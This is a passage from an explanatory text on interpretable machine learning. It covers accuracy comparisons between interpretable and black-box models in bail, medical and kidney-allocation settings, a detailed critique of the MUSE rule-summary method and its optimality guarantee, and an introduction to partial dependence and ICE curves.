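Rudin's best-known comparison is between the three CORELS rules and COMPAS. On the Broward County records, the two made similar proportions of each kind of error. This is a strong argument against paying for a secret score, but a weak one against complex models, because COMPAS isn't a complex model. Rudin herself says it would be interpretable if it were not secret. Measuring how much accuracy simple models lose, if any, requires comparing them with the best complex ones.

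Wang and colleagues did this in 2020 with records of 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky. They tried to predict six kinds of new crime over six months and over two years, twelve problems in all. The table gives AUCs for one of these, any new crime within two years.

| Model | Broward County | Kentucky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
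| Logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Decision tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Points score (RiskSLIM) | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | no scores available |

The Broward figures vary by about 0.02 from one part of the data to another, so most of the differences in that column mean little. The Kentucky figures vary much less. XGBoost was the best black box on all twelve Kentucky problems, and the best interpretable model was never more than 0.015 behind it. The researchers base their conclusion that interpretable models predict as well as black boxes on these results.

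That conclusion holds for additive models but not for points scores. On the two-year problems in Kentucky, RiskSLIM was between 0.027 and 0.051 behind XGBoost. At the largest gap, out of 1,000 pairs of people in which one committed a new crime and the other did not, XGBoost would rank about 759 pairs correctly and the points score about 708. A judge can learn the score in ten seconds, but it is less accurate because it leaves out a lot of information. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. It can therefore produce only four estimates, from 12% to 73%, and it gives a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same number of arrests the same estimate.

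The existing tools did no better. In Kentucky the Public Safety Assessment, which is also a points score, performed about as well as RiskSLIM, and the EBM was 0.040 ahead of it. A court could get most of the available gain in accuracy without a black box, but it would have to give up scoring by hand.

Wang and colleagues also tested models from each place in the other. In Kentucky, an EBM built on Broward County records had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.750 for one built on Kentucky records. The corresponding AUCs for XGBoost were 0.689 and 0.757. Moving models from Kentucky to Broward County lowered the AUC by 0.051 for the EBM and 0.042 for XGBoost. These losses are several times larger than the gap between the EBM and XGBoost models built and tested in Kentucky. One difference between the places is that new crimes were most common among people in their early to mid thirties in Kentucky,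 but among those under 30 in Broward County. Some of the loss may have other causes. The Kentucky records counted only charges that led to a conviction, while the Broward records counted any charge, and the Broward models were built on limited data from fewer than 2,000 people. A court choosing a model should probably worry more about where the model's data came from than about whether it is an EBM or a black box.

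### Early evidence from hospitals

Caruana and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2015 with the pneumonia records in which they had found the asthma pattern. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, and the two black boxes, a random forest and boosted trees, had 0.846 and 0.849. A readable additive model did slightly better, with 0.854, or 0.858 once it included pairs of features.

They then tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using nearly 4,000 features per patient. The additive model with pairs and the boosted trees both scored about 0.783. Logistic regression, the simplest model, scored only 0.752 because its straight lines missed patterns that the additive model's curves captured.

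A third case is a competition that the American credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay a loan, and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on the company's data, and she and her colleagues won one of the prizes with an additive model they entered instead of a black box.

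### Comparisons from 2026

These studies used a handful of datasets and the software of their day. In July 2026 Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six methods on 40 datasets. Sixteen of them were artificial, built to test particular kinds of interaction. The other 24 were real, from fields such as health, credit and marketing, and gave these averages:

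| Method | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| Rules taken from trees (RuleFit) | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML, first version | 0.900 | 140 |
| IAIML, second version | 0.898 | 134 |

IAIML is Krishnamoorthy's own method, which combines a limited number of short patterns in a weighted sum. A "part" is something a reviewer would have to inspect: a final branch of a boosted tree, a cell in one of the EBM's tables, or a rule. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that these are not equally hard to read, so the last column is only a rough measure of size.

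The additive model and the boosted trees perform almost equally well. The compact methods are about one AUC point behind, with less than a tenth of the parts. On three small medical datasets of 155 to 768 patients, the better version of IAIML beat every other method by 0.5 to 1 point. Krishnamoorthy suggests that a small model is less easily misled by chance patterns when there are few patients. Picking the better of two versions slightly overstates the method's performance, but the explanation is plausible, and many hospital datasets are small.

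Compact models can miss some patterns. In one of the artificial datasets, the outcome depended on combinations of three features at a time, and all six methods did little better than guessing. In another, two useful pairs of features were hidden among 100. IAIML scored 0.960 and the EBM 0.956, while XGBoost scored 0.881. A black-box model can represent almost any interaction, but training may not find it.

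*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, counting a method twice if it can predict both quantities and yes-or-no outcomes. For quantities, such as a length of stay, the methods had a clear ranking, with the EBM at the top. For yes-or-no outcomes, which are what bail and pneumonia models predict, the EBM was slightly ahead and most of the others were too close to rank. Nothing the researchers measured about a dataset, such as its size or the balance of its outcomes, helped much to predict which method would do best, so a hospital would have to try several. Sparse trees were smaller than ordinary ones and nearly as accurate, but took about a hundred times longer to build.

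Billa and colleagues compare interpretable models only with one another, so their results can't show whether a black box would be more accurate. On that question they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, and describe it as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

None of these comparisons includes a tabular foundation model, the newest kind of black box for structured data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases and new ones, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned boosted trees by a wide margin. An additive model that matches XGBoost may therefore be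 less accurate than the best black box. Chance limits the accuracy of every method, so it is uncertain how much a court or hospital would gain from such a model. Either could find out by comparing the models on its own records.

### Which kidneys to offer out of turn

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by using readable rules for one medical decision. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient. The organ procurement organisations that find recipients must normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and some kidneys deteriorate while one patient after another turns them down. An organisation can skip the order to save a kidney, but this is unfair to the patients it passes over. The researchers tried to predict which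 kidneys a patient would accept within the first 100 offers.

Of 21,574 test kidneys, a single decision tree classified about 78.8% correctly, a random forest about 80.1% and XGBoost about 81.5%. A model that used only the standard index of donor quality classified about 73.9% correctly. The tree thus achieved nearly two-thirds of XGBoost's improvement over the index. XGBoost classified about 580 more kidneys correctly than the tree, a gap of 2.7 percentage points.

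Pollack and colleagues then built a system that uses readable rules only where enough evidence supports them. Let p be the chance that a patient accepts a kidney within 100 offers. Keeping to the order has an expected loss of 1 − p, because the kidney may go to waste. Skipping it has an expected loss of βp, where β measures how bad it is to pass people over unnecessarily. The two are equal when p = 1/(1 + β). The researchers treated wasting a kidney as twice as bad as skipping the order unnecessarily, so they set β at 0.5, and the system skips the order when p is below two-thirds.

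The value of p for any group of kidneys is uncertain. Suppose that a rule covers 300 past kidneys and that patients accepted 270 of them early. The 99% confidence interval for p runs from about 85% to 94%, which is entirely above two-thirds, so the system keeps to the order. If another rule covers only 30 kidneys and patients accepted 21 of them early, the interval runs from about 47% to 86%. This interval includes two-thirds, so the rule makes no recommendation. The system has two sets of rules, one from the decision tree and one of 80 rules drawn from the random forest. If neither set makes a recommendation, or if they disagree, the system leaves the decision to a person.

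The rules classified 93.5% of the test kidneys, and XGBoost classified the other 6.5% in place of the person. The system performed about as well as the random forest and slightly worse than XGBoost alone. Since XGBoost classified the deferred kidneys in both cases, the lost accuracy must come from the kidneys that the rules classified. Deferring uncertain groups doesn't recover that loss, because a confidence interval describes a group's average. In a group where patients accept 90% of kidneys early, XGBoost may still identify some of the other 10%.

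The loss of accuracy is modest, but the percentages don't measure how many kidneys each model would save. They measure agreement with what patients and their doctors accepted in the past, and some of those decisions may have been mistaken. The researchers could check for this because the rules were readable. They had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical research and asked it to look especially at those that skip the order because of high creatinine. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly, sometimes because of an injury they may recover from.

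### Images, written notes and large datasets

Rudin's argument depends on features that already mean something. A single pixel in a chest X-ray means nothing by itself, so a points score for pixels would be useless, and neural networks are far more accurate than other models on such data. Rudin accepts this and proposes making the networks more readable. She describes one that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of pictures from its training data and adding up the similarities. It might match the head to one sparrow's and the throat to another's. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

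That is encouraging, but a bird-watcher who learns that the network rates two heads as similar still doesn't know whether it compared their shape, colour or lighting. This matters in medicine. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of machine. A doctor who saw that word highlighted would spot the problem. If the network had instead relied on a difference in contrast between two machines, highlighting part of the lung would probably not reveal it.

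Written notes are similar. A model that gives points for single words will treat "history of asthma" and "no history of asthma" almost alike, while a large language model can usually tell them apart. A hospital could use a language model to turn the notes into features, such as "asthma: yes", and then use an additive model to make the prediction. Doctors could read the additive model and check a sample of the features against the notes, though they could not follow how the language model produced those features.

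The size of the dataset matters too. No black box consistently beat logistic regression on the Broward County data, which covered fewer than 2,000 people, but XGBoost beat it by 0.014 to 0.032 on every problem in the Kentucky data, which covered a quarter of a million. Larger datasets reveal subtler patterns, and complex models can fit more of them. The EBM, which is also flexible, recovered about half or more of XGBoost's lead over logistic regression on most of the two-year problems.

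### Is a model with thousands of terms still readable?

Much of the case against a trade-off rests on additive models, so it matters whether people can follow them. The EBMs in Krishnamoorthy's comparison averaged 3,273 table cells across all 40 datasets, about twice as many parts as XGBoost. The cells form curves, and a person can take in a curve at a glance instead of reading its cells one by one. But a model like the one for hospital readmissions has thousands of curves, and when a feature also appears in several pairs, its own curve shows only part of its effect.

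Researchers do not use the word "interpretable" consistently. Wang and colleagues class logistic regression as non-interpretable when it uses many features, because a person would have to keep track of too many weights. Yet they class the EBM as interpretable, although it can use just as many features and has a curve for each. Billa and colleagues distinguish more carefully between models that a person could work through from beginning to end, such as a small tree, and models whose parts each make sense separately. The EBM is in the second group.

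A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model only needs to be able to inspect its parts separately. A specialist can look through 50 curves in an afternoon and notice that the one for asthma slopes the wrong way. With 4,000 curves, the hospital would have to start with those that affect the most patients and might never reach the rest. A judge with ten minutes for a hearing can't review even 50. The software can list the few terms that contributed most to a defendant's estimate, and unlike the weights from LIME, these are the numbers the model actually added up, but the judge would still see only a small part of the calculation. A points score fits on a card, but in Kentucky using one lowered AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

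Whether people understand a model needs to be tested. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) asked people to work with models from two areas of public policy. They measured how well participants could predict a model's output, identify its most important feature, and felt they understood it. Participants could understand the black boxes about as well as the interpretable models, and the researchers suggest that extra information about a model may have confused some of them. This is a reason not to assume that a judge will understand a model because a computer scientist calls it interpretable. It is weaker evidence about review by specialists, since predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing that the model treats asthma as a protection against death.

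## How can a black box be summarised as rules for each kind of case?

A hospital or court may still use a black box because it is more accurate or because the contract with its supplier has years to run. Its doctors or judges may then want a summary of how the black box treats particular kinds of case. Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Leskovec, four computer scientists who argued that doctors and judges need such a summary, built two tools to produce it. They introduced BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations) in 2017 and expanded it into MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) two years later. "Subspace" is their word for a region. Both tools use the same form of rule, scoring formula and search, so what follows about MUSE also applies to BETA.

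MUSE needs a set of cases and the label the black box gives each one, such as "depressed" or "healthy". The user may also name features of interest. MUSE doesn't use the black box's inner workings, so it can summarise a neural network or a secret formula, as long as somebody can run the model on the cases. It produces a surrogate made of if-then rules, grouped by region.

### Rules within regions

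Each rule is a triple (q, s, c), where q describes a region, s is a condition within it, and c is the label. If q is "smokes", s is "doesn't exercise" and c is "depressed", the rule is "for patients who smoke, if they don't exercise, the black box predicts depression." Both q and s can combine several predicates, which are single tests such as "age 50 or over". Rules with the same q appear together under one heading. Lakkaraju and colleagues call the result a two-level decision set.

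The rules have no order. In a rule list like the ones CORELS produces, a reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind to understand a later one. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, tested unordered rules without the grouping by region. People answered multiple-choice questions about the model's predictions 17% more accurately and 22% faster with unordered rules than with a list.

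When rules have no order, a case may match none of them or several. MUSE gives unmatched cases a default label, the one the black box most often gave such cases in the training data. If a case matches several rules, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the black box most often. Neither method gives the reader much of a reason for the label, so MUSE looks for rules that leave few cases unmatched and seldom overlap.

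### Scoring two explanations by hand

The 100 patients below are invented, as is the black box that labelled them.

| Smokes | Exercises | Sleeps badly | Patients | Black box's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes | 20 | depressed |
| yes | no | no | 10 | depressed |
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | depressed |
| yes | yes | no | 15 | healthy |
| no | no | yes | 10 | depressed |
| no | no | no | 10 | healthy |
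| no | yes | yes | 5 | healthy |
| no | yes | no | 25 | healthy |

One possible explanation has four rules:

- For patients who smoke: if they don't exercise, depressed; if they exercise, healthy.
- For patients who don't smoke: if they sleep badly, depressed; if they sleep well, healthy.

Another has three:

- For patients who smoke: if they don't exercise, depressed; if they sleep badly, depressed.
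- For patients who don't smoke: if they exercise, healthy.

MUSE compares explanations on five measures. Cover is the number of cases that match at least one rule. Disagreement is the number of cases matching each rule that the black box labels differently from the rule, added up over all rules. Rule overlap is the number of cases that two rules share, added up over all pairs, and the published formula counts every pair twice. The number of predicates measures length, and counts the predicates in a region's description again for every rule in that region. Feature overlap counts features that appear both in a region's description and in a rule's condition, since MUSE is designed to use different features for the two.

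With equal weights, and leaving out some constants for the moment, the score is

cover − disagreement − rule overlap − predicates − feature overlap

| Measure | Four rules | Three rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover | 100 | 65 |
| Disagreement | 10 | 0 |
| Rule overlap | 0 | 40 |
| Predicates | 8 | 6 |
| Feature overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 82 | 19 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |

Both explanations give the black box's label for 90 of the 100 patients, but their scores differ greatly. The three-rule explanation leaves 35 patients unmatched. The black box labels 25 of them healthy, so "healthy" becomes the default label, which differs from the black box's label for the other ten. Disagreement is still 0 because it counts only errors made by rules. An explanation can therefore have low disagreement and still be poor if its rules match few cases, which is why the score also rewards cover.

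MUSE's overlap penalty is harsher than it needs to be, because it applies even when the overlapping rules agree. Twenty patients who smoke, don't exercise and sleep badly match two of the three rules, and both rules label them "depressed". A doctor might even like having two reasons. Interpretable Decision Sets measured overlaps between rules with the same label separately from overlaps between rules with different labels, but MUSE combines the two.

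The weights are also hard to choose because the parts of such a score have different scales, as Filip and Kliegr (2019) point out in *PyIDS*, a new implementation of Interpretable Decision Sets. In the example, one extra predicate counts against the rules as much as one wrongly labelled patient. If the table had 33,000 patients in the same proportions, there would be 3,300 disagreements instead of ten but still only eight predicates, so equal weights would hardly discourage long rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues set every weight to 100 at first, then lower them one at a time. They stop when fewer than 95% of the cases in a small validation set match a rule, when more than 5% match several, or when the labels no longer agree closely enough with the black box's.

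### Finding the rules

MUSE chooses rules from a list of candidates, which it builds using Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations that occur often in data. Apriori starts with single predicates, keeps those that are true of at least 1% of cases, joins them into pairs, keeps the pairs that are common enough, and so on. Any description of a region can then go with any condition and any label, so 100 descriptions, 100 conditions and two labels give 20,000 possible rules.

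The 1% threshold makes small groups of unusual patients harder to describe. In a set of 33,458 people, a description has to fit at least 335 to become a candidate. A group of 200 patients on whom the black box behaves strangely therefore can't have a region of its own, although two broader descriptions, one in q and one in s, may together pick it out. In *Diverse Rule Sets*, Zhang and Gionis (2020) make a related objection to Interpretable Decision Sets, which picks its candidates in the same way. They point out that a combination can be common just because each of its parts is common, without helping to predict a case's label. Their method samples rules that separate the labels well and overlap little.

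To keep the explanation short, Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed in their experiments at most 20 rules, seven predicates in any q or s, and five regions.

The search begins with the single rule that has the highest score. At each step it can delete a rule, or add one and remove up to three others to make room. Suppose it has reached the three-rule explanation above, with its score of 19. It could then improve the explanation like this:

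1. Delete "smokes, sleeps badly: depressed". The overlap disappears and the score rises to 56.
2. Add "smokes, exercises: healthy". This rule matches 20 more patients and is wrong about five, so the score rises to 69.
3. Replace "doesn't smoke, exercises: healthy" with "doesn't smoke, sleeps well: healthy", which matches 35 patients instead of 30. The score is now 74.
4. Add "doesn't smoke, sleeps badly: depressed", for a score of 82.

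The result is the four-rule explanation. Fidelity fell from 90% to 85% at the first step and finally returned to 90%. When no change raises the score by more than a tiny fraction, the search sets the chosen rules aside and starts again with the remaining candidates. It runs four times in all and returns the best result.

This search can be slow because, with 20,000 candidates and 20 rules already chosen, a single step has about 27 million possible exchanges. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) used two-level rules and the same kind of search in a tool called AReS, which summarises what people could change about themselves to get a different decision from a model. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that the search was the bottleneck in AReS and sped it up by keeping only the candidates that performed best.

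When a user names some features, only the list of region descriptions changes. If a doctor asks about exercise and smoking, MUSE keeps only the descriptions that use just those two features, but the conditions of the rules inside each region can still use any feature. The penalty for feature overlap discourages rules that mention smoking again inside a region of smokers, but doesn't forbid them.

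Customising an explanation can make it less faithful. If a doctor asked how the invented black box treats people who sleep badly, the regions would have to be "sleeps badly" and "sleeps well". Four non-overlapping rules of the same simple form could then reach at most 85% fidelity, compared with 90% when the regions are based on smoking. The doctor would have to accept either longer rules or more mismatches with the black box.

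### What the guarantee is worth

Lakkaraju and colleagues say that MUSE's explanations come with a guarantee of near-optimal quality. The search comes from Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*. They proved that it finds a set whose score is at least

1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

of the best possible score, where k is the number of limits and δ is a small number that the user chooses. With three limits this is about 3/16, which Lakkaraju and colleagues round to one fifth. The proof holds only if the score is never negative, if rules bring diminishing returns, and if every limit has a mathematical structure called a matroid.

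The scores in the example could be negative, since they subtract penalties from cover. MUSE avoids this by subtracting each penalty from a constant at least as large as the penalty is supposed to get. The full objective is to maximise

λ₁(P − predicates) + λ₂(O − feature overlap) + λ₃(O′ − rule overlap) + λ₄(cover) + λ₅(F − disagreement)

The λs are the weights. If there are N cases, a candidate regions, b candidate conditions and at most W predicates in any of them, the constants are

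P = 2Wab, O = Wab, O′ = N(ab)², F = Nab

Adding constants doesn't change which explanation is best, but it makes the guarantee almost meaningless. Suppose the candidates for the 100 invented patients are the six single predicates ("smokes", "doesn't smoke" and so on), so that a and b are 6 and W is 1. Then P is 72, O is 36, O′ is 129,600 and F is 3,600, for a total of 133,308. With every weight at 1, the four-rule explanation scores 133,390, the three-rule one 133,327 and one with no rules 133,308. No explanation can score more than 133,408, so the empty one already has 99.9% of the maximum, while the guarantee requires only 19%.

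Changing the weights doesn't fix this. In this example, the guarantee would rule out an empty explanation only if covering one more patient were worth more than 150 disagreements. A search with those weights would choose rules that match everyone, almost regardless of whether their labels were right.

*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) offers a method with a more useful guarantee. It can handle a reward minus a penalty, which most older methods can't because the difference may be negative. The method guarantees a score of at least 63% of the best set's reward, minus the whole of that set's penalty. Cover would qualify as the reward, and predicates and disagreement as penalties. If the four-rule explanation were the best one available, the guaranteed score would be about 63 − 18 = 45, while an empty explanation scores 0. However, the method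 can't include rule overlap, which depends on pairs of rules, or a limit on the number of regions.

The limit on regions is a problem for MUSE's own proof too. In a matroid, if two sets of rules are within the limit and one is smaller, you can add some rule from the larger set to the smaller one without exceeding the limit. This holds for the limit on the number of rules, and for the limit on width, which each rule meets or fails by itself. It doesn't hold for the limit on regions, although Lakkaraju and colleagues state that it "similarly" does. With the limit of five regions that they used, one set could have a rule for each of five regions, and another could have six rules for a sixth region. Both sets are allowed, but adding any rule from the larger set to the smaller one would make six regions.

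Choosing the regions first and running a separate search for each choice can fix this flaw. If a doctor asks about exercise and smoking, with yes or no for each, there are eight possible descriptions and 56 ways to choose five of them. With 100 descriptions, there are more than 75 million ways to choose five, so the fix is practical only for customised explanations.

Diminishing returns can also fail because of how MUSE measures feature overlap. Suppose an explanation has one rule, "sleeps badly, smokes: depressed". Adding "smokes, exercises: healthy" creates a region based on smoking, a feature that the existing condition already uses, so the penalty rises by one. If the explanation also had the rule "smokes, doesn't exercise: depressed", that region would already exist and the penalty wouldn't rise. The new rule therefore adds more value to the larger explanation than to the smaller one,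 which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

MUSE may still find good rules, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments. *GLOBE-CE* (2023), by researchers who later worked on AReS, calls the formal guarantees "largely a misdirection of efforts", because a search that is fast in theory can still take too long with a huge list of candidates. Exact methods are another option for small problems. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) uses a solver for logical formulas to find the set of rules with the smallest total length. Applying such a method to a black box's labels could prove that no shorter explanation exists.

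### How closely the rules matched the black boxes

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested BETA only on the records of about 33,000 people from an online health portal, some of whom had been diagnosed with depression. For MUSE, they added records of 86,152 defendants from American courts between 1990 and 2009, and of 21,713 school students who had graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out. They trained several kinds of black box on these records, including neural networks and boosted trees, and summarised each one.

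MUSE was compared with three other methods. Interpretable Decision Sets was trained on the black box's labels instead of the real outcomes. Bayesian Decision Lists produces an ordered list of rules. The third method was a version of LIME that used small sets of rules in place of linear models.

For a neural network trained on the depression data, MUSE and Interpretable Decision Sets needed about the same number of rules to reach a given fidelity, but MUSE's rules were shorter. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 predicates per rule, while the competing methods needed at least 20. The BETA paper gives a fidelity of about 85% for what seems to be the same comparison. Lakkaraju and colleagues report similar results for the other data and black boxes.

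Ten predicates per rule is still a lot to read, but the official count overstates the explanation's length because it counts a region's description again for every rule in that region. Suppose 20 rules are divided among five regions, and each rule has four predicates in q, which describes the region, and six in s. The official count is 200, but only 140 predicates appear on the page.

It is also hard to say how good a fidelity of 80% is. If the network called 75% of patients healthy, a single rule that calls every patient healthy would have a fidelity of 75%. The papers don't report what share of patients the network called healthy. They also don't report fidelity separately for each region. Overall fidelity, like overall accuracy, can be high even when it is low in one region, and a doctor who asks about patients over 80 needs to know how well the rules describe the model for those patients.

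Between 95% and 98% of cases matched at least one of MUSE's rules, and overlap was only 1% to 2%. These figures partly reflect the tuning, which stopped before cover fell below 95% or overlap rose above 5%. Interpretable Decision Sets, with its weights tuned in the same way, did about as well here but much worse in other tests. In the original tests by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 14% to 22% of cases needed the default label or a tie-break. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) ran it on twelve datasets in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* and found that its rules matched only 35% of test cases on average. Those rules predicted real outcomes, which are noisier than a black box's labels, but rules on a hospital's own data may still match fewer than 95% of patients.

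Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested customised explanations, picking the features of interest at random 100 times. The methods they compared with MUSE can't be customised, so the researchers split the data by every combination of the chosen features and ran each of those methods separately on every part. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than Interpretable Decision Sets and 38% fewer than the ordered lists. This is good evidence for choosing regions and rules together. If a black box treats smokers the same whether or not they exercise, MUSE can describe all smokers in one region, while the other methods had to describe those who exercise and those who don't separately.

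Other researchers would have trouble repeating these experiments. Filip and Kliegr report that the datasets used for Interpretable Decision Sets, which supplied MUSE's bail and school records, aren't public. When they tried open datasets of similar size, Interpretable Decision Sets took too long to run even with their faster program, although the original paper had led them to expect otherwise.

### Could people use the rules?

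In an online study, 33 people each saw one of three explanations of the neural network for depression and answered five questions. One question described a 65-year-old woman and asked whether the reader could be absolutely sure from the explanation that she was healthy, and if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with customised explanations. For a question about a patient who smokes and doesn't exercise, for example, they saw regions based on smoking and exercise.

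| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian Decision Lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The differences in accuracy are small. If the 33 people formed equal groups, each group gave 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over Interpretable Decision Sets is about three correct answers. The time saving is more impressive, since customised explanations halved the time people took to answer, which would matter to a busy doctor. But the researchers had matched each explanation to its question in advance, whereas a doctor would have to work out which features to ask about and then ask. The BETA and MUSE papers give identical figures, so they report the same study.

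Another 12 people compared MUSE with LIME, and all of them said they would rather use MUSE for questions like these. This isn't surprising, since LIME explains one prediction at a time and doesn't show which other patients its explanation applies to. In preliminary discussions, people had found it almost impossible to answer the questions with LIME.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers marked the answers against the explanation rather than the neural network. Someone who read the rules perfectly got full marks even where the rules were wrong about the network. Suppose an explanation has a fidelity of 85% and people apply it correctly 94.5% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, they would be right about the network's label for about 81% of patients. They would be right even less often about who is actually depressed, unless the network were very accurate.

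The papers don't report that any participants were doctors or judges. Someone without medical training can work out which rule applies to a 65-year-old woman. The study's tasks didn't include noticing that a rule made no medical sense or deciding whether to rely on the network for a particular patient, which were the main reasons for wanting an explanation by region.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, came closer to this with law students. They built a bail model that used race and gender, which the students had said such a model should leave out. Six students explored it with MUSE and could ask, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one said they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and a student who asks about race already suspects something. Still, a customised explanation can answer such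 a question when a general one may not, and other summaries of the same model misled many of the students who saw them.

### What the rules leave out

The labels in MUSE's bail data record whether a judge released the defendant, not whether the defendant later came to court, so a black box trained on them predicts what judges do. If MUSE then produces the rule "for defendants with earlier missed dates, if the charge is a felony, not released", a judge learns how other judges have treated such defendants. The rule doesn't estimate risk, and a judge who thought it did would be mistaking past decisions for facts about defendants. For their own study, Lakkaraju and Bastani used about 32,000 defendants whom judges had released, with labels that recorded whether each one had fled or committed a new crime. These labels do describe what defendants did, but the data leave out everyone who was kept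 in jail.

Labels also discard the size of a risk. Suppose that a black box puts the risk of death at 4% for pneumonia patients with asthma and 9% for similar patients without it, and that the hospital labels anything under 10% "low risk". Both groups get that label, so a doctor who used MUSE to compare them would see the same rules for both and miss the dangerous pattern that researchers found in the pneumonia records. More labels, such as one for every two percentage points, would reveal the pattern but require more rules.

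The feature that defines two regions may not be the reason their rules differ. If the patients with asthma are mostly young, the black box's labels may depend on their age rather than their asthma. MUSE describes the labels of the patients in the data and doesn't test what would happen if one feature changed. Some other methods divide the feature space according to changes in a feature's effect.

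A two-level decision set can also predict outcomes directly, instead of serving as a surrogate for a black box. Lakkaraju and Bastani trained one on what released defendants had done, and it predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants they had set aside for testing. The BETA and MUSE papers measure only how well their rules imitate a black box, not how well the same kind of rules would predict outcomes. Before buying a black box, a hospital or court could test whether such rules predict outcomes as well as the black box does. If they did nearly as well, it could use the rules instead, and every explanation would then match the model exactly.

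## How can regions be found where a feature's effect stays the same?

MUSE's rules give the label that a black box assigns to each group of patients, but they don't show how the prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. For example, a doctor might want to know how the estimated risk changes as the dose of a drug rises. The usual way to show this is a partial dependence plot, which has one curve per feature.

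To draw the curve for dose, an analyst takes the records of, say, 500 patients, changes the dose in every record to 10 mg, runs the black box on all 500 and averages the predictions. That gives one point on the curve. The analyst then repeats this for 20 mg, 30 mg and so on. If f is the model and n the number of patients, the height of the curve at dose x is

PD(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all patients i of f(x, other features of patient i)

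The same calculation gives a separate curve for each patient, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves.

The average curve is a good summary only if the individual curves have similar shapes. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, using a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. The average curve for hour of the day describes neither working days, when predictions peak at commuting times, nor other days, when they peak around midday.

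### A drug that helps some patients and harms others

An average can also make a strong effect disappear. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use this artificial model:

f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

X₂ and X₃ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and X₁ averages zero. X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1.

Suppose that f is a risk score for patients taking a drug. X₁ is the dose, measured from the usual dose, and X₂ shows which of two versions of a gene the patient has. X₃ is 1 for patients with diabetes and −1 for the rest, and X₄ is blood sugar, measured from the average. The dose then has these effects on the score:

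| Dose (X₁) | Gene version A (X₂ = 1) | Gene version B (X₂ = −1) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Each extra unit of the dose raises the score by 3 for patients with version A of the gene and lowers it by 3 for those with version B. These effects cancel out on average, so the partial dependence curve is flat, and a doctor who saw only that curve would conclude that the dose makes no difference. If the analyst divides the patients by gene version, a single straight line describes the effect of dose exactly in each region.

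These slopes describe the model and may be wrong about the drug, just as the pneumonia rule was wrong about the danger of asthma.

### Choosing where to split

The formula in this example shows where to split, but for a black box, a program has to search for the regions. REPID, published in 2022, does this for one feature at a time. GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends it to several at once.

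Both programs look for regions in which the ICE curves have similar shapes. They first subtract each curve's own average, so that a patient whose risk is high at every dose doesn't count as different. If hᵢ(x) is the height of patient i's adjusted curve at dose x, and h̄(x) is the average height in the region, the spread of the curves is

R = the sum, over all doses x and patients i, of (hᵢ(x) − h̄(x))²

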